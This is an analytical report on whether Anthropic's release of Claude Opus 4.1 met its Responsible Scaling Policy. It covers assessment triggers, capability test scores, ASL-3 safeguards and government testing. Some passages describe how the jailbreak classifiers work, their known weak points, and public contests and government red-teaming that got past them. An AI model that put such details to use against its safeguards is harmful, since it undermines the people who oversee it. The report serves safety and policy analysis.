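The calculation depends on that series of comparable models. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) proposed tracking a model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, which falls fairly smoothly as compute grows. By version 2.2, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. It called this an open research question and said it might replace the metric with a similar one.

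This measure suits Opus 4.1 poorly. The model seems most likely to have been Opus 4 with further training, in which case its pretraining had not changed. A figure taken during pretraining would then show no gain, even if later training had greatly improved the model's knowledge of laboratory work. Anthropic could compare the finished models instead, but it would need a series of models with similar fine-tuning and different amounts of compute, and it has not published such a series.

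Anthropic knew about this weakness. It explains that it measures fine-tuning in calendar time because it does "not yet have a metric" for the effect of such improvements. The calendar test was therefore the one meant for updates like Opus 4.1.

Anthropic's own estimates of the pace of progress show how the two tests fit together. In a footnote on a different threshold, it puts the average growth in training compute for leading models from 2018 to 2024 at 4.2 times a year. Better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after pretraining added a factor of about 3, which Anthropic calls an informal estimate. Multiplied together, these give about 35 times a year. At a rate of r times a year, the gain over d days is r^(d/365):

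| Source of progress | Rate per year | Gain in 75 days | Gain in six months | Time to reach 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements after pretraining only | 3 times | 1.25 times | 1.7 times | 15 months |
| All three sources | 35 times | 2.1 times | 5.9 times | 4.7 months |

A new generation of models benefits from all three sources, so it would usually meet the compute test before the calendar test. A model improved only by later training would meet the calendar test first, at less than half of the 4-times compute limit. At average rates, the rule was therefore stricter with updates than the 4-times limit alone would have been.

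Progress may not come at an average rate. A successful round of reinforcement learning could produce a year's improvement in two months. Neither the time elapsed nor the amount of pretraining compute would show that jump, so Anthropic would have to notice it in the finished model.

### What a comprehensive assessment contains

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic has to show that a model is unlikely to reach any relevant capability threshold, even allowing for ordinary improvements that other people might make to it afterwards. The work has four parts:

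1. Threat mapping. Anthropic identifies the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and argues that it has not left out any large risk.
2. Evaluation. It runs tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and checks that a low score is not the fault of the test.
3. Elicitation. It tries to get the best performance a realistic attacker could get. The testers use versions of the model without safety training, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. They also allow for fine-tuning, expert prompting and added software.
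4. Forecasting. It makes an informal estimate of how far the results will improve before the next round.

Anthropic says full testing should ideally be finished within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. Staff put the findings in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether there is a good enough case that the model has not crossed the threshold. If there isn't, Anthropic must act as though it has. Before deployment, they share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

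Opus 4.1 got much less testing than this. Anthropic ran only automated tests, without human trials or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. It also did not ask its government partners to test the model before release.

### Anthropic's argument, premise by premise

In the addendum, Anthropic takes only a few sentences to explain why no new assessment was due. Written out in full, the argument is:

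1. Anthropic must run a comprehensive assessment only if a model is notably more capable than the last one it assessed comprehensively, or if the Responsible Scaling Officer orders one.
2. The last such model was Opus 4.
3. Opus 4.1 had gained less than 4 times in effective compute over Opus 4.
4. Less than six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.
5. The officer did not order an assessment.
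6. Therefore no comprehensive assessment was due.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The addendum states the rule as the policy does, except that it leaves out the officer's discretion, so it is not known whether the officer considered ordering an assessment. Opus 4 is a sound baseline because Anthropic ran a full round of tests on it before its release in May.

Six months had not passed when Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, 75 days after Opus 4. The policy does not make clear whether the count starts when a model is tested or when it is released, but the result is the same either way. Six months from the release of Opus 4 would have been 22 November. For six months to have passed since testing, Anthropic would have had to test Opus 4 before 5 February, and the model's training data included web pages from as late as March.

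The claim about effective compute is harder to check. Anthropic states that Opus 4.1 "does not meet either criterion" but gives no effective-compute figure for the model as a whole or for any one domain, and does not say how it made the comparison.

The 14% rise in METR's time horizon allows a rough estimate of the gain in effective compute. If horizons double every seven months, a 14% rise is about 40 days of normal progress. At Anthropic's average growth in effective compute of 35 times a year, 40 days gives a gain of about 1.5 times. A gain of 4 times would take 142 days and would have lifted the horizon by nearly 60%, to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

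This estimate supports Anthropic only weakly. METR's first interval for Opus 4.1 was wide enough to include 2 hours 40 minutes. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, whereas the compute test covers every domain in which Anthropic was worried about catastrophic risk. A model could gain little in coding and more in biology. Anthropic's automated biology tests are better evidence on biology, and they showed little change.

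So the gain was very likely below 4 times. The missing figure still matters because Anthropic both applied the rule and had an interest in the result. Finding Opus 4.1 notably more capable would have added about a month of work to a release that was 75 days in the making. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic later saw a similar problem in its policy, which gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a capability threshold, because reaching one would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. Nothing suggests that Anthropic bent the rule for Opus 4.1. But if it had published the figure and briefly explained how it got it, readers could have checked the one premise they currently have to take on trust.

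### Were the tests really voluntary?

Anthropic concluded that it did not have to run new evaluations, but says it still carried out "voluntary automated testing" to track the model's progress and check its safety assumptions.

Calling the testing "voluntary" is only partly right. The compute test is based on performance on automated tests, so Anthropic could not know that Opus 4.1 was below the limit without running some. The policy also requires a preliminary assessment before the company decides whether to do more. Its statement that no "further" testing is necessary for a model below the standard implies that some testing has already taken place.

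The addendum has two possible readings. Anthropic may have carried out a preliminary assessment that it did not describe, then run the published tests as an extra. In that case "voluntary" is accurate, but the addendum omits the evidence on which Anthropic based its decision. Or the published tests may have been the preliminary assessment, in which case at least some of them were compulsory. The addendum gives some support to the second reading, because Anthropic introduces the results as "consistent with" a model that is not notably more capable, which is what a preliminary assessment is meant to establish.

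Either way, Anthropic did more than its policy required. It compared the two models on tests for the ASL-4 thresholds and published the scores, including some that had gone down, when a short, unpublished internal check would have been enough. Whether such tests are voluntary matters mainly for the next release, because Anthropic could drop voluntary tests without breaking its policy but could not drop them if they are the preliminary assessment.

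### Could many small updates slip through?

Anthropic compares each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, not with the last one it released. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the threshold indefinitely by releasing improvements in small steps.

Suppose Anthropic had followed Opus 4 with a series of updates 75 days apart, each 1.5 times better in effective compute than the one before, and had given none of them a comprehensive assessment:

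| Update | Days since Opus 4 | Gain over previous model | Gain over Opus 4 | Assessment due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No |
| Second | 150 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | No |
| Third | 225 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | Yes, by the calendar |
| Fourth | 300 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times | Yes, by both tests |

If gains were measured only against the previous model, no update would ever trigger the compute test. With Opus 4 as the fixed baseline, the fourth update passes the threshold, since 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 5.1. The calendar test is met earlier, at the third update. The lighter tests on Opus 4.1 did not reset either count, because they were not a comprehensive assessment.

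The time-based rule also applied to existing models that had not changed, because the policy counts better prompting and agent software among the improvements that accumulate. Even if Anthropic had released nothing after Opus 4, it would have had to reassess that model in November.

A model with 3.9 times the baseline's effective compute needs no assessment. Whether that is safe depends on how far the baseline model was from dangerous capabilities. Under version 1.0, Anthropic aimed to design its tests to give a warning while a model was still 6 times short, in effective compute, of the capability that worried it. Because the interval between tests was smaller than this buffer, a model that narrowly passed could grow by 4 times before the next test and still be 1.5 times short.

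Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in version 2.0 but kept the interval, because it had found that it could not measure the buffer with any confidence. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the 6-times margin. From then on, the forecast in each comprehensive assessment took the buffer's place. That is more honest than using a number nobody could verify, but the 4-times interval was no longer tied to any known margin of safety.

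### From three months to six

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test its models for the capabilities of the next safety level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the three-month limit to six months.

Anthropic's main reason, given in the policy's changelog, was that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and developing better methods. It also had trouble keeping to the schedule, and its last round under the old rule finished three days late. Anthropic says the delay gave its staff time to draw out the models' abilities better, but some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several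 attempts. Omitting these techniques can make a dangerous model look safe, so there is a case for running fewer, better tests.

Critics thought the change weakened the policy, and they objected partly to its wording. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, without saying how often. The critics wanted it to commit plainly to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that it already said this.

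The critics had the stronger argument about the wording. Under the policy, an assessment becomes due after six months, but Anthropic does not have to finish it by then. Ideally it would finish within about another month, but that is not a firm deadline, and a late routine check could add more time. Anthropic probably meant six months, as some of the critics agreed. But outsiders use such policies to hold the company to account, and for that they need a date they can check.

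The more serious objection was that the six-month interval stays the same no matter how fast AI is improving or how close a model is to a threshold. Six months may be fine while models are far from dangerous. When they are close, and improving faster, a developer would do better to test the final version of each model before release. But every release would then have to wait for the tests, and the people running them would be under pressure to hurry. Anthropic had just reported that kind of pressure under the three-month rule.

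Opus 4.1 was within both limits if the count starts from the release of Opus 4 on 22 May. Three months from that date was 22 August, 17 days after Opus 4.1 came out. If the count starts from the testing of Opus 4, the change could have mattered, because any tests Anthropic completed before 5 May 2025 would have been more than three months old by 5 August.

Even then, the old three-month rule might not have required more than Anthropic did. It required more frequent testing than its successor, but not necessarily a full round of human trials each time. Version 1.0 allowed testing in stages, with simple automated tests first and harder ones only if the early results were concerning, so the automated tests that Anthropic ran on Opus 4.1 might have satisfied it.

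### Was the threshold too loose?

There has to be some threshold for full testing, because developers fine-tune their models constantly. If every change needed a month of expert testing, they would release fewer improvements or run the tests badly. A fix that makes a model less likely to help with weapons could also be delayed for weeks while testers checked whether the model had become more capable of helping with them.

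Such a threshold should exempt a release like Opus 4.1 from full testing. Anthropic had tested its predecessor thoroughly less than three months earlier and had already applied stronger safeguards. The model would have needed a large and surprising jump in capability to reach the next set of thresholds, and no test by Anthropic or anyone else found such a jump.

But the rule would also have allowed much larger changes without a comprehensive assessment. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which had a far larger coding gain than Opus 4.1, came out 124 days after the original. Counted from release, that was past the old three-month limit but well within the six-month limit that had taken effect a week earlier. Under the new rule, only the compute test or the officer's judgement could have required a comprehensive assessment, and the compute test works poorly for a model improved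 mainly after pretraining.

Anthropic could have tightened the rule without fully testing every update. It could have required a full assessment whenever a finished model's scores on biology and AI research tests rose by a set amount, whatever the cause. The company was already running those tests on Opus 4.1 and comparing the results with Opus 4, but it had not said in advance how large a difference would lead to a full assessment.

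### How other rules would have treated Opus 4.1

OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP is its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to running its evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled, a stricter threshold than Anthropic's. The version in force in August 2025 set no compute threshold. It covered every frontier model that OpenAI planned to release to the public, but incremental updates only if they brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

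Under OpenAI's framework, Opus 4.1 would probably have counted as an incremental update and not required new testing. But it was also Anthropic's most capable public model, so one could argue that it was a frontier model. The framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI, which had already decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, is about disclosure more than testing. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

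It is therefore unclear whether Opus 4.1 would have needed a report. A two-point gain in coding seems too small to be a substantial modification, but Anthropic described the model as an upgrade and customers were paying for it. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and Anthropic has not published the figure for either model. The question might not have mattered much in practice, because the addendum already contained most of what such a report has to cover.

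The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to Anthropic's rule. Developers who sign it, as Anthropic did, send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. They must also send an update at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

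Opus 4.1 would probably not have needed an immediate update on these terms, because Anthropic's tests found no material change, but the next six-month update would have covered it. The EU's rules for such models may not yet have applied to it, though. They took effect on 2 August 2025, three days before the release, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats later training by the same company as part of the same model, so Opus 4.1 shared the later deadline if it was Opus 4 with further training. If Anthropic had pretrained it separately, it was a new model and the duties applied at once. Anthropic has not disclosed which it was.

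Anthropic dropped the "notably more capable" rule in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has neither the 4-times limit nor the six-month trigger for a comprehensive assessment. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models. If it releases a "significantly more capable" model between reports, a term it does not define, it must also publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle.

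The new approach has advantages for a model like Opus 4.1. Anthropic would almost certainly have judged it not significantly more capable than Opus 4, so it would have needed no separate discussion, but it would have appeared in the next Risk Report with every other model then on sale. Williams and Freund point out that these reports go further than system cards, because Anthropic must assess the overall level of risk and explain why it decided to proceed. They add that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Opus 4.1 was still in service when the policy changed, so the new rules applied to it for its last five months.

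Later revisions changed the baseline. In version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model with those in its most recent Risk Report, so small gains could add up between reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead compares a new model with every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, even if only in a system card. That could bring back the problem of small steps. If Anthropic publishes a short risk analysis with each update, each update becomes the baseline for the next, and a series of 1.5-times gains might never produce a "significantly more capable" model. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem because they must cover all the models on sale. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

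| Rule | When an updated model needs new work | What the developer must do | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 (2023) | 4 times the effective compute, or three months | Test for the next safety level | Not due if counted from release; possibly due if counted from testing |
| RSP 2.2 (2025) | 4 times the effective compute, or six months | Comprehensive assessment | Not due, assuming the gain was under 4 times |
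| RSP 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | "Significantly more capable", undefined | Publish a risk analysis | Not due; covered by the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | New frontier model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain | Evaluate dangerous capabilities | Probably not due |
| SB 53 (2026) | "Substantially modified", left to the developer to define | Publish a transparency report | Unclear |
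| EU Code (2025) | Material change, or six months for the most capable models | Update the report to the AI Office | Probably not due until the six-month update |

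## What carrying over the ASL-3 designation assumed, and what the capability tests found

Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 the same ASL-3 designation as Opus 4 without repeating all the tests behind it. This assumed that Opus 4 was well short of the next level, that Opus 4.1 was only slightly more capable, and that the existing safeguards would work equally well on the new model. The published test results make a large increase in dangerous capabilities very unlikely, but they are too noisy to rule out a moderate one. Anthropic published very little about how the safeguards performed on Opus 4.1.

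### What "precautionary" meant

The weapons threshold for ASL-3 is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. After testing a model against this threshold, Anthropic can be in one of three positions:

- It has shown that the model is below the threshold. This was its conclusion about Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2.
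- It has shown that the model has reached the threshold.
- It has shown neither. This was its position on Opus 4.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), doubt leads to the same safeguards as a positive finding.

Opus 4's results were close to the ASL-3 threshold. In a planning exercise run by Anthropic, people who could use Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% average for people with only the internet. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant added risk. It judged 2.5 too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, which seems right, since each group had only eight to ten people. Opus 4 also scored 0.83 on one automated biology task, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as evidence that a model has reached the threshold.

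Test results were only part of the reason for the designation. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get stronger protections, even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted them working before they became compulsory and expected to need practice. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if further testing showed Opus 4 was below the threshold. In August it still described the designation as precautionary for both models, so it had apparently not settled the question.

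Opus 4.1 inherited the ASL-3 designation, which already treats a model as though it had passed the first weapons threshold, so a small gain in biology capabilities would not make the designation wrong. The designation would be too low only if Opus 4.1 needed ASL-4.

### The two halves of the standard

The deployment half of ASL-3 makes a model harder to misuse. It relies mainly on classifiers, separate language models that read what users send and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of dangerous information as it appears. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly against universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's protections on many different questions. It expects that someone trying to build a weapon would need help dozens of times over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked once would be of limited use. Anthropic also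 pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, looks for misuse in past traffic, and retrains the classifiers when someone finds a new way around them.

The security half of ASL-3 uses more than 100 controls to make the model's weights harder to steal. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights needs a second person's approval. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out.

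Anthropic aims these controls at criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, and excludes government hackers who target the company specifically. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version, which applied to Opus 4.1, excluded all sophisticated insiders.

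### The argument for carrying ASL-3 over

In the addendum, Anthropic refers readers to the May system card for the reasons behind ASL-3. The argument for applying it to the new model has to be something like this:

1. Opus 4 was below the thresholds for ASL-4.
2. Opus 4.1 is not significantly more capable than Opus 4.
3. The ASL-3 safeguards work as well on Opus 4.1 as on Opus 4.
4. Therefore ASL-3 is enough for Opus 4.1.

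The first two premises depend on each other, because the closer Opus 4 was to ASL-4, the less Opus 4.1 could have improved and still be safe to treat in the same way.

Anthropic had two higher thresholds to consider. A model would reach the weapons threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced government programme that already has expert teams. It would reach the AI research threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher.

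The evidence that Opus 4 fell short of the AI research threshold was strong. Four Anthropic researchers tried the model on their own work for over two hours, and none thought it could replace a junior colleague. Opus 4 also scored 0.355 on a suite of small research projects, and Anthropic had decided in advance that any score below 0.6 would rule out its having reached the threshold.

For weapons, the case depended more on judgement. One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned versions of the model for two days and found that it gave some help in at least one place but was about as capable overall as Sonnet 3.7, which was far from the threshold. Opus 4 also failed most of a set of automated computational biology tasks. Anthropic described its work on this threshold as "still preliminary". The first premise is therefore probably true in both fields, but an outside reader has less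 evidence for it in biology.

### What Anthropic ran on Opus 4.1, and what it left out

| Kind of test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated biology tests | Yes | Most of them |
| Trial of how much the model helps people | Yes | No |
| Expert red-teaming | Yes | No |
| First AI research suite | Yes | Only the tests still hard enough to be informative |
| Second AI research suite | Yes | No |
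| Survey of Anthropic's researchers | Yes | No |
| Security challenges | Full set, including simulated networks | A subset |
| Capability tests by the US and UK governments | Yes | No |

Leaving out the human trial mattered little, because the trial tests for the ASL-3 weapons threshold and Anthropic was already acting as though Opus 4.1 had passed that threshold. A new trial might have helped to decide whether Opus 4.1 needed ASL-3, but it would have provided little evidence about ASL-4.

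The other omissions matter more. The conversations with the biosecurity expert were the best evidence that Opus 4 was below the higher weapons threshold, and the second research suite and the staff survey were among the best evidence that it was below the research threshold. Without them, Anthropic had to rely on the automated tests to show that Opus 4.1 had not changed much.

Anthropic also does not say in the addendum which version of the model it tested. For Opus 4, it tested several versions from different points in training, some without safety training, and compiled all their scores for the people who decided on the designation. If Anthropic tested only the finished Opus 4.1, refusals may have lowered its scores a little. The effect is not always large, since the finished Opus 4 did better on one biology task than the version without safety training.

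### The results

The biology scores hardly changed. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 and Opus 4 scored 0.47 on "creative biology", a set of questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4.1 improved slightly on two of the six computational biology tasks. On four of the six, it still scored below the threshold under which Anthropic concludes that a model clearly cannot do the work. On two longer biology tasks, one score rose from 0.84 to 0.86 and the other fell from 0.72 to 0.67.

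In software, AI research and computer security, the results went in both directions:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | More than 21 |
| Speeding up low-level code, best run | 72.65 times | 58.47 times | Not reached |
| Forecasting error, best run (lower is better) | 6.15 | 6.54 | Not reached |
| Text-based reinforcement learning, best score | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |
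| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.99 times | 2.84 times | 4 times |
| Teaching a four-legged robot to move, best run | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Writing a compiler, basic tests passed | 64.4% | 74.4% | 90% |
| Writing a compiler, advanced tests passed | 9.4% | 6.8% | 90% |
| Security challenges solved, of 35 | 16 | 18 | None set |

The 42 software problems are those in SWE-bench Verified that should take a person more than an hour. Opus 4 was 4.4 problems short of the threshold and Opus 4.1 was 2.6 short, so the point release closed about two-fifths of the gap. This is less alarming than it sounds because the threshold is an early checkpoint, well below the ability to replace a researcher. Passing it would mainly have required Anthropic to have strong security in place and to start testing for the full research threshold, and it had already done both. In May, Opus 4 had also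 passed Anthropic's other test for the same checkpoint.

The robot task is the only one in the table where either model passed the threshold. Opus 4.1 passed in one of 30 trials, on an easier version of the task.

The RSP sets no formal threshold for computer security. Anthropic tested the model on 35 challenges from Cybench, a public collection of exercises in finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts.

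### Why the falls and rises look like noise

Six of the seven AI research scores got worse. If the two models were equally good and each score were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen about one time in eight. So there is no good reason to think Opus 4.1 was either worse or better at AI research.

Four of these scores are unstable because Anthropic records only the best run. If a model usually speeds up a piece of code by a factor of 30 but occasionally finds a trick that gives 70, its score depends mostly on whether it found the trick in that set of runs. An average over all the runs would be much steadier.

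The mixed results are not enough to show that chance was responsible, because further training can improve a model at one thing and make it worse at another. In May, Anthropic had seen different versions of the same model do best in different fields. Some tasks also depend on a particular skill. Sonnet 4, the smaller model, beat Opus 4 on three of the seven research scores, and did so consistently on the text-based task.

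Better evidence comes from Opus 4, for which Anthropic published two sets of scores. It scored 0.45 on creative biology in May and 0.47 in August. The model had not changed, but its score rose by twice the reported gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1.

The Cybench scores are stranger, because Opus 4's August score is lower than its May result implies. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had solved 22 of the 39 challenges it ran, out of 40 in the collection. The August subset of 35 leaves out five of the 40, so it must include at least 17 of those 22, but Opus 4's August score is 16. Anthropic does not explain the difference. It may have run the model again or changed the setup, but either way Opus 4 was no longer credited with at least one challenge it had solved in May, and the gain reported for Opus 4.1 is only two.

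Even without this discrepancy, a gain of two challenges would be weak evidence. In the most favourable case, Opus 4.1 solved everything that Opus 4 did and two more, so the models differed on only two challenges. If they were equally capable, both differences would favour the same model half the time by chance.

The software result is more reliable, because Anthropic's method averages ten runs. Even if each model had a 50% chance of solving each of the 42 problems, the standard error of the difference between the models would be about 1.4 problems. It is probably smaller, because the models nearly always solve some problems and nearly always fail others. A gain of 1.8 could well be real for these problems, and it fits the small coding improvement on the full benchmark.

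Anthropic explained the score changes inconsistently. It attributed the lower scores to "expected performance fluctuations" but described the cyber gain as "consistent with enhanced reasoning and coding capabilities", and it did not estimate how large normal fluctuations are. On the published figures, chance explains the cyber gain of two extra security challenges at least as well as it explains most of the falls.

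### What tests this noisy could have missed

Similar scores may mean that the model barely changed, or that the test is too imprecise to detect the change. On creative biology, each model's score had a margin of error of 0.09. If those are 95% margins and the two results are independent, the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.14 (an improvement of almost a third). The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models answered the same questions.

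Small steps can also add up. Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 on the same test, Opus 4 scored 0.45 in May, and Opus 4.1 scored 0.48. Each step and the total rise are well within the margin of error, but a steady real improvement would produce the same pattern. In the May system card, Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold, and for that reason it did not treat the test as strong evidence against ASL-4. The addendum lists the test under its ASL-4 rule-out evaluations without repeating the warning.

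That leaves the six computational biology tasks as the main automated evidence on the higher weapons threshold, but they also have faults. In May, about half of the Claude 4 models' answers to one task were above the lower bar, so Anthropic could not say the models were clearly unable to do it. Anthropic had also found that models could score well on some tasks by looking up or remembering published results, which makes a high score hard to interpret.

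The security challenges could have hidden a large improvement, because a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 96% chance of doing that. A new model that succeeded in nine out of ten would be far more useful to an attacker, but the challenge would count as solved for both. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of fifty has a 45% chance of solving a challenge, so luck largely decides the results on the hardest ones. Publishing the success rate for each challenge would have fixed both problems, and Anthropic must already have had the data.

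Similarly, one success in 30 trials on the robot task is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%.

This amount of noise could not easily have hidden a jump to ASL-4. A model that could replace a junior researcher should do well on most of the research tasks, and Opus 4.1 failed nearly all of them, several by a wide margin. It passed fewer than 7% of the advanced compiler tests, against a threshold of 90%. The automated tests were therefore enough to conclude that Opus 4.1 had not reached ASL-4 in AI research. In biology they support the same conclusion less firmly, and the case for Opus 4.1 still depends largely on the expert's assessment of Opus 4 and on the assumption that 75 days of further work added little dangerous knowledge. That assumption is reasonable, since no biology score rose by more than a few points, but the tests do not prove it.

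### Do the safeguards work as well on the new model?

The security protections of ASL-3 are straightforward to carry over because the controls that protect a model's weights do not depend on how the model behaves. If Anthropic stored the weights of Opus 4.1 in the same systems under the same controls, they were about as hard to steal as those of Opus 4.

The deployment half is less simple, because its safeguards depend partly on the model itself. An attacker has to get past the classifiers, overcome the model's refusals, and still receive an answer good enough to use. The classifiers are separate programs and can guard a new model unchanged, but further training could strengthen or weaken the model's refusals. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also relies partly on the observation that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse, and this effect might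 be smaller in a more capable model.

In the addendum, Anthropic reports no new expert red-teaming of the safeguards and no test of the classifiers on Opus 4.1. It did test the model's refusals, and the results were slightly better than for Opus 4. But those tests used single, plain requests, so they could not show how well the whole system would resist a skilled and persistent attacker.

Anthropic's rules did not clearly require it to review the safeguards again for Opus 4.1. The RSP requires the safeguards to be reapproved at least once a year. Anthropic's safeguards report also says that its Responsible Scaling Officer will reconsider them before the company deploys a "novel model", or a model whose capabilities or behaviour differ significantly from those of existing models. Anthropic could reasonably say that Opus 4.1 was neither, and it has not published such a review for the release.

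Much of the evidence for the safeguards had come from other models. In a public contest that tested an earlier set of classifiers than the one used on Opus 4, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight harmful questions, but only four got through all eight, after an average of about 50 hours each. Anthropic then ran a reward programme for jailbreaks before launching Opus 4, with the new classifiers applied to Sonnet 3.7. One of its automated tests used answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

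If classifiers tested on Sonnet 3.7 can be trusted on Opus 4, they can be trusted more easily on Opus 4.1, since the step from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 is much smaller. This seems stronger than the objection that the safeguards were not thoroughly tested on Opus 4 either, so Opus 4.1 inherited evidence that was already second-hand. Anthropic worries more about the differences between the contest and the deployed system than about the differences between models. It warns that the deployed classifiers are smaller, and that it tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to beat.

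The third premise is also modest. It requires the safeguards to work as well as before, and nobody claimed that they were unbreakable. Later that year, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way past the protections of every leading AI system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

### What the government institutes tested

The UK government's institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Opus 4 for dangerous capabilities before its release. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic states that it "did not conduct new pre-deployment evaluations with external government partners".

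Five weeks later, Anthropic's account seemed to change. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that both institutes evaluated several versions of the classifiers "on models like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 prior to deployment".

The two statements can both be true, because they most likely refer to different kinds of test. Capability tests measure how much harm a model could do without protections, while safeguard tests measure whether an attacker can get past those protections. Anthropic's statement in the addendum comes at the end of the capability results, and the earlier government tests it mentions were capability tests. The September post describes attempts to break the classifiers under an arrangement that had been running for about a year and was not tied to any one release. The institutes could therefore have been attacking the classifiers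 on an early copy of Opus 4.1 in July without either government testing the model's knowledge of biology.

The distinction between the two is not entirely clear. Anthropic also gave the institutes versions of its models with no protections, which it says were useful for "capability benchmarking", but it does not name the models or give dates. "Prior to deployment" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the model's release or to the introduction of each new version of the classifiers.

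If the institutes did test the safeguards on Opus 4.1 before August, that is the best evidence for the third premise, and it is odd that Anthropic left it out of the addendum. But Anthropic has published no separate results for Opus 4.1. According to what it did publish, the government testers found several serious weaknesses, some of them after the classifiers were already in use, and one led Anthropic to rebuild part of the system rather than patch it. Fixing these problems probably made the safeguards better by the time Opus 4.1 came out, but the findings also mean that the safeguards Anthropic approved in May had faults its own tests had missed.

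Neither government has supplied the missing detail. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the American centre and the UK AI Security Institute worked together to look for security problems in Anthropic's systems, but it names no model. The UK institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work as voluntary.

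Because the work was voluntary, Anthropic could release Opus 4.1 without new capability tests by either government and without breaking any rule. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the company declined to let the UK institute test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release, and that the decision caused concern inside the British government.

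## Whether the model's behaviour had changed: refusals, alignment and reward hacking

Opus 4.1 refused harmful requests more reliably than Opus 4, and Anthropic found no clear change in the model's behaviour in most other respects. As with the capability tests, this does not show that there was no change. If a model does something alarming in one conversation out of 500, a tester who runs 50 conversations has a 90% chance of never seeing it. Anthropic ran 1,160 conversations per model in its main behavioural test, which reduces the chance of missing it to about 10%.

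### Refusals

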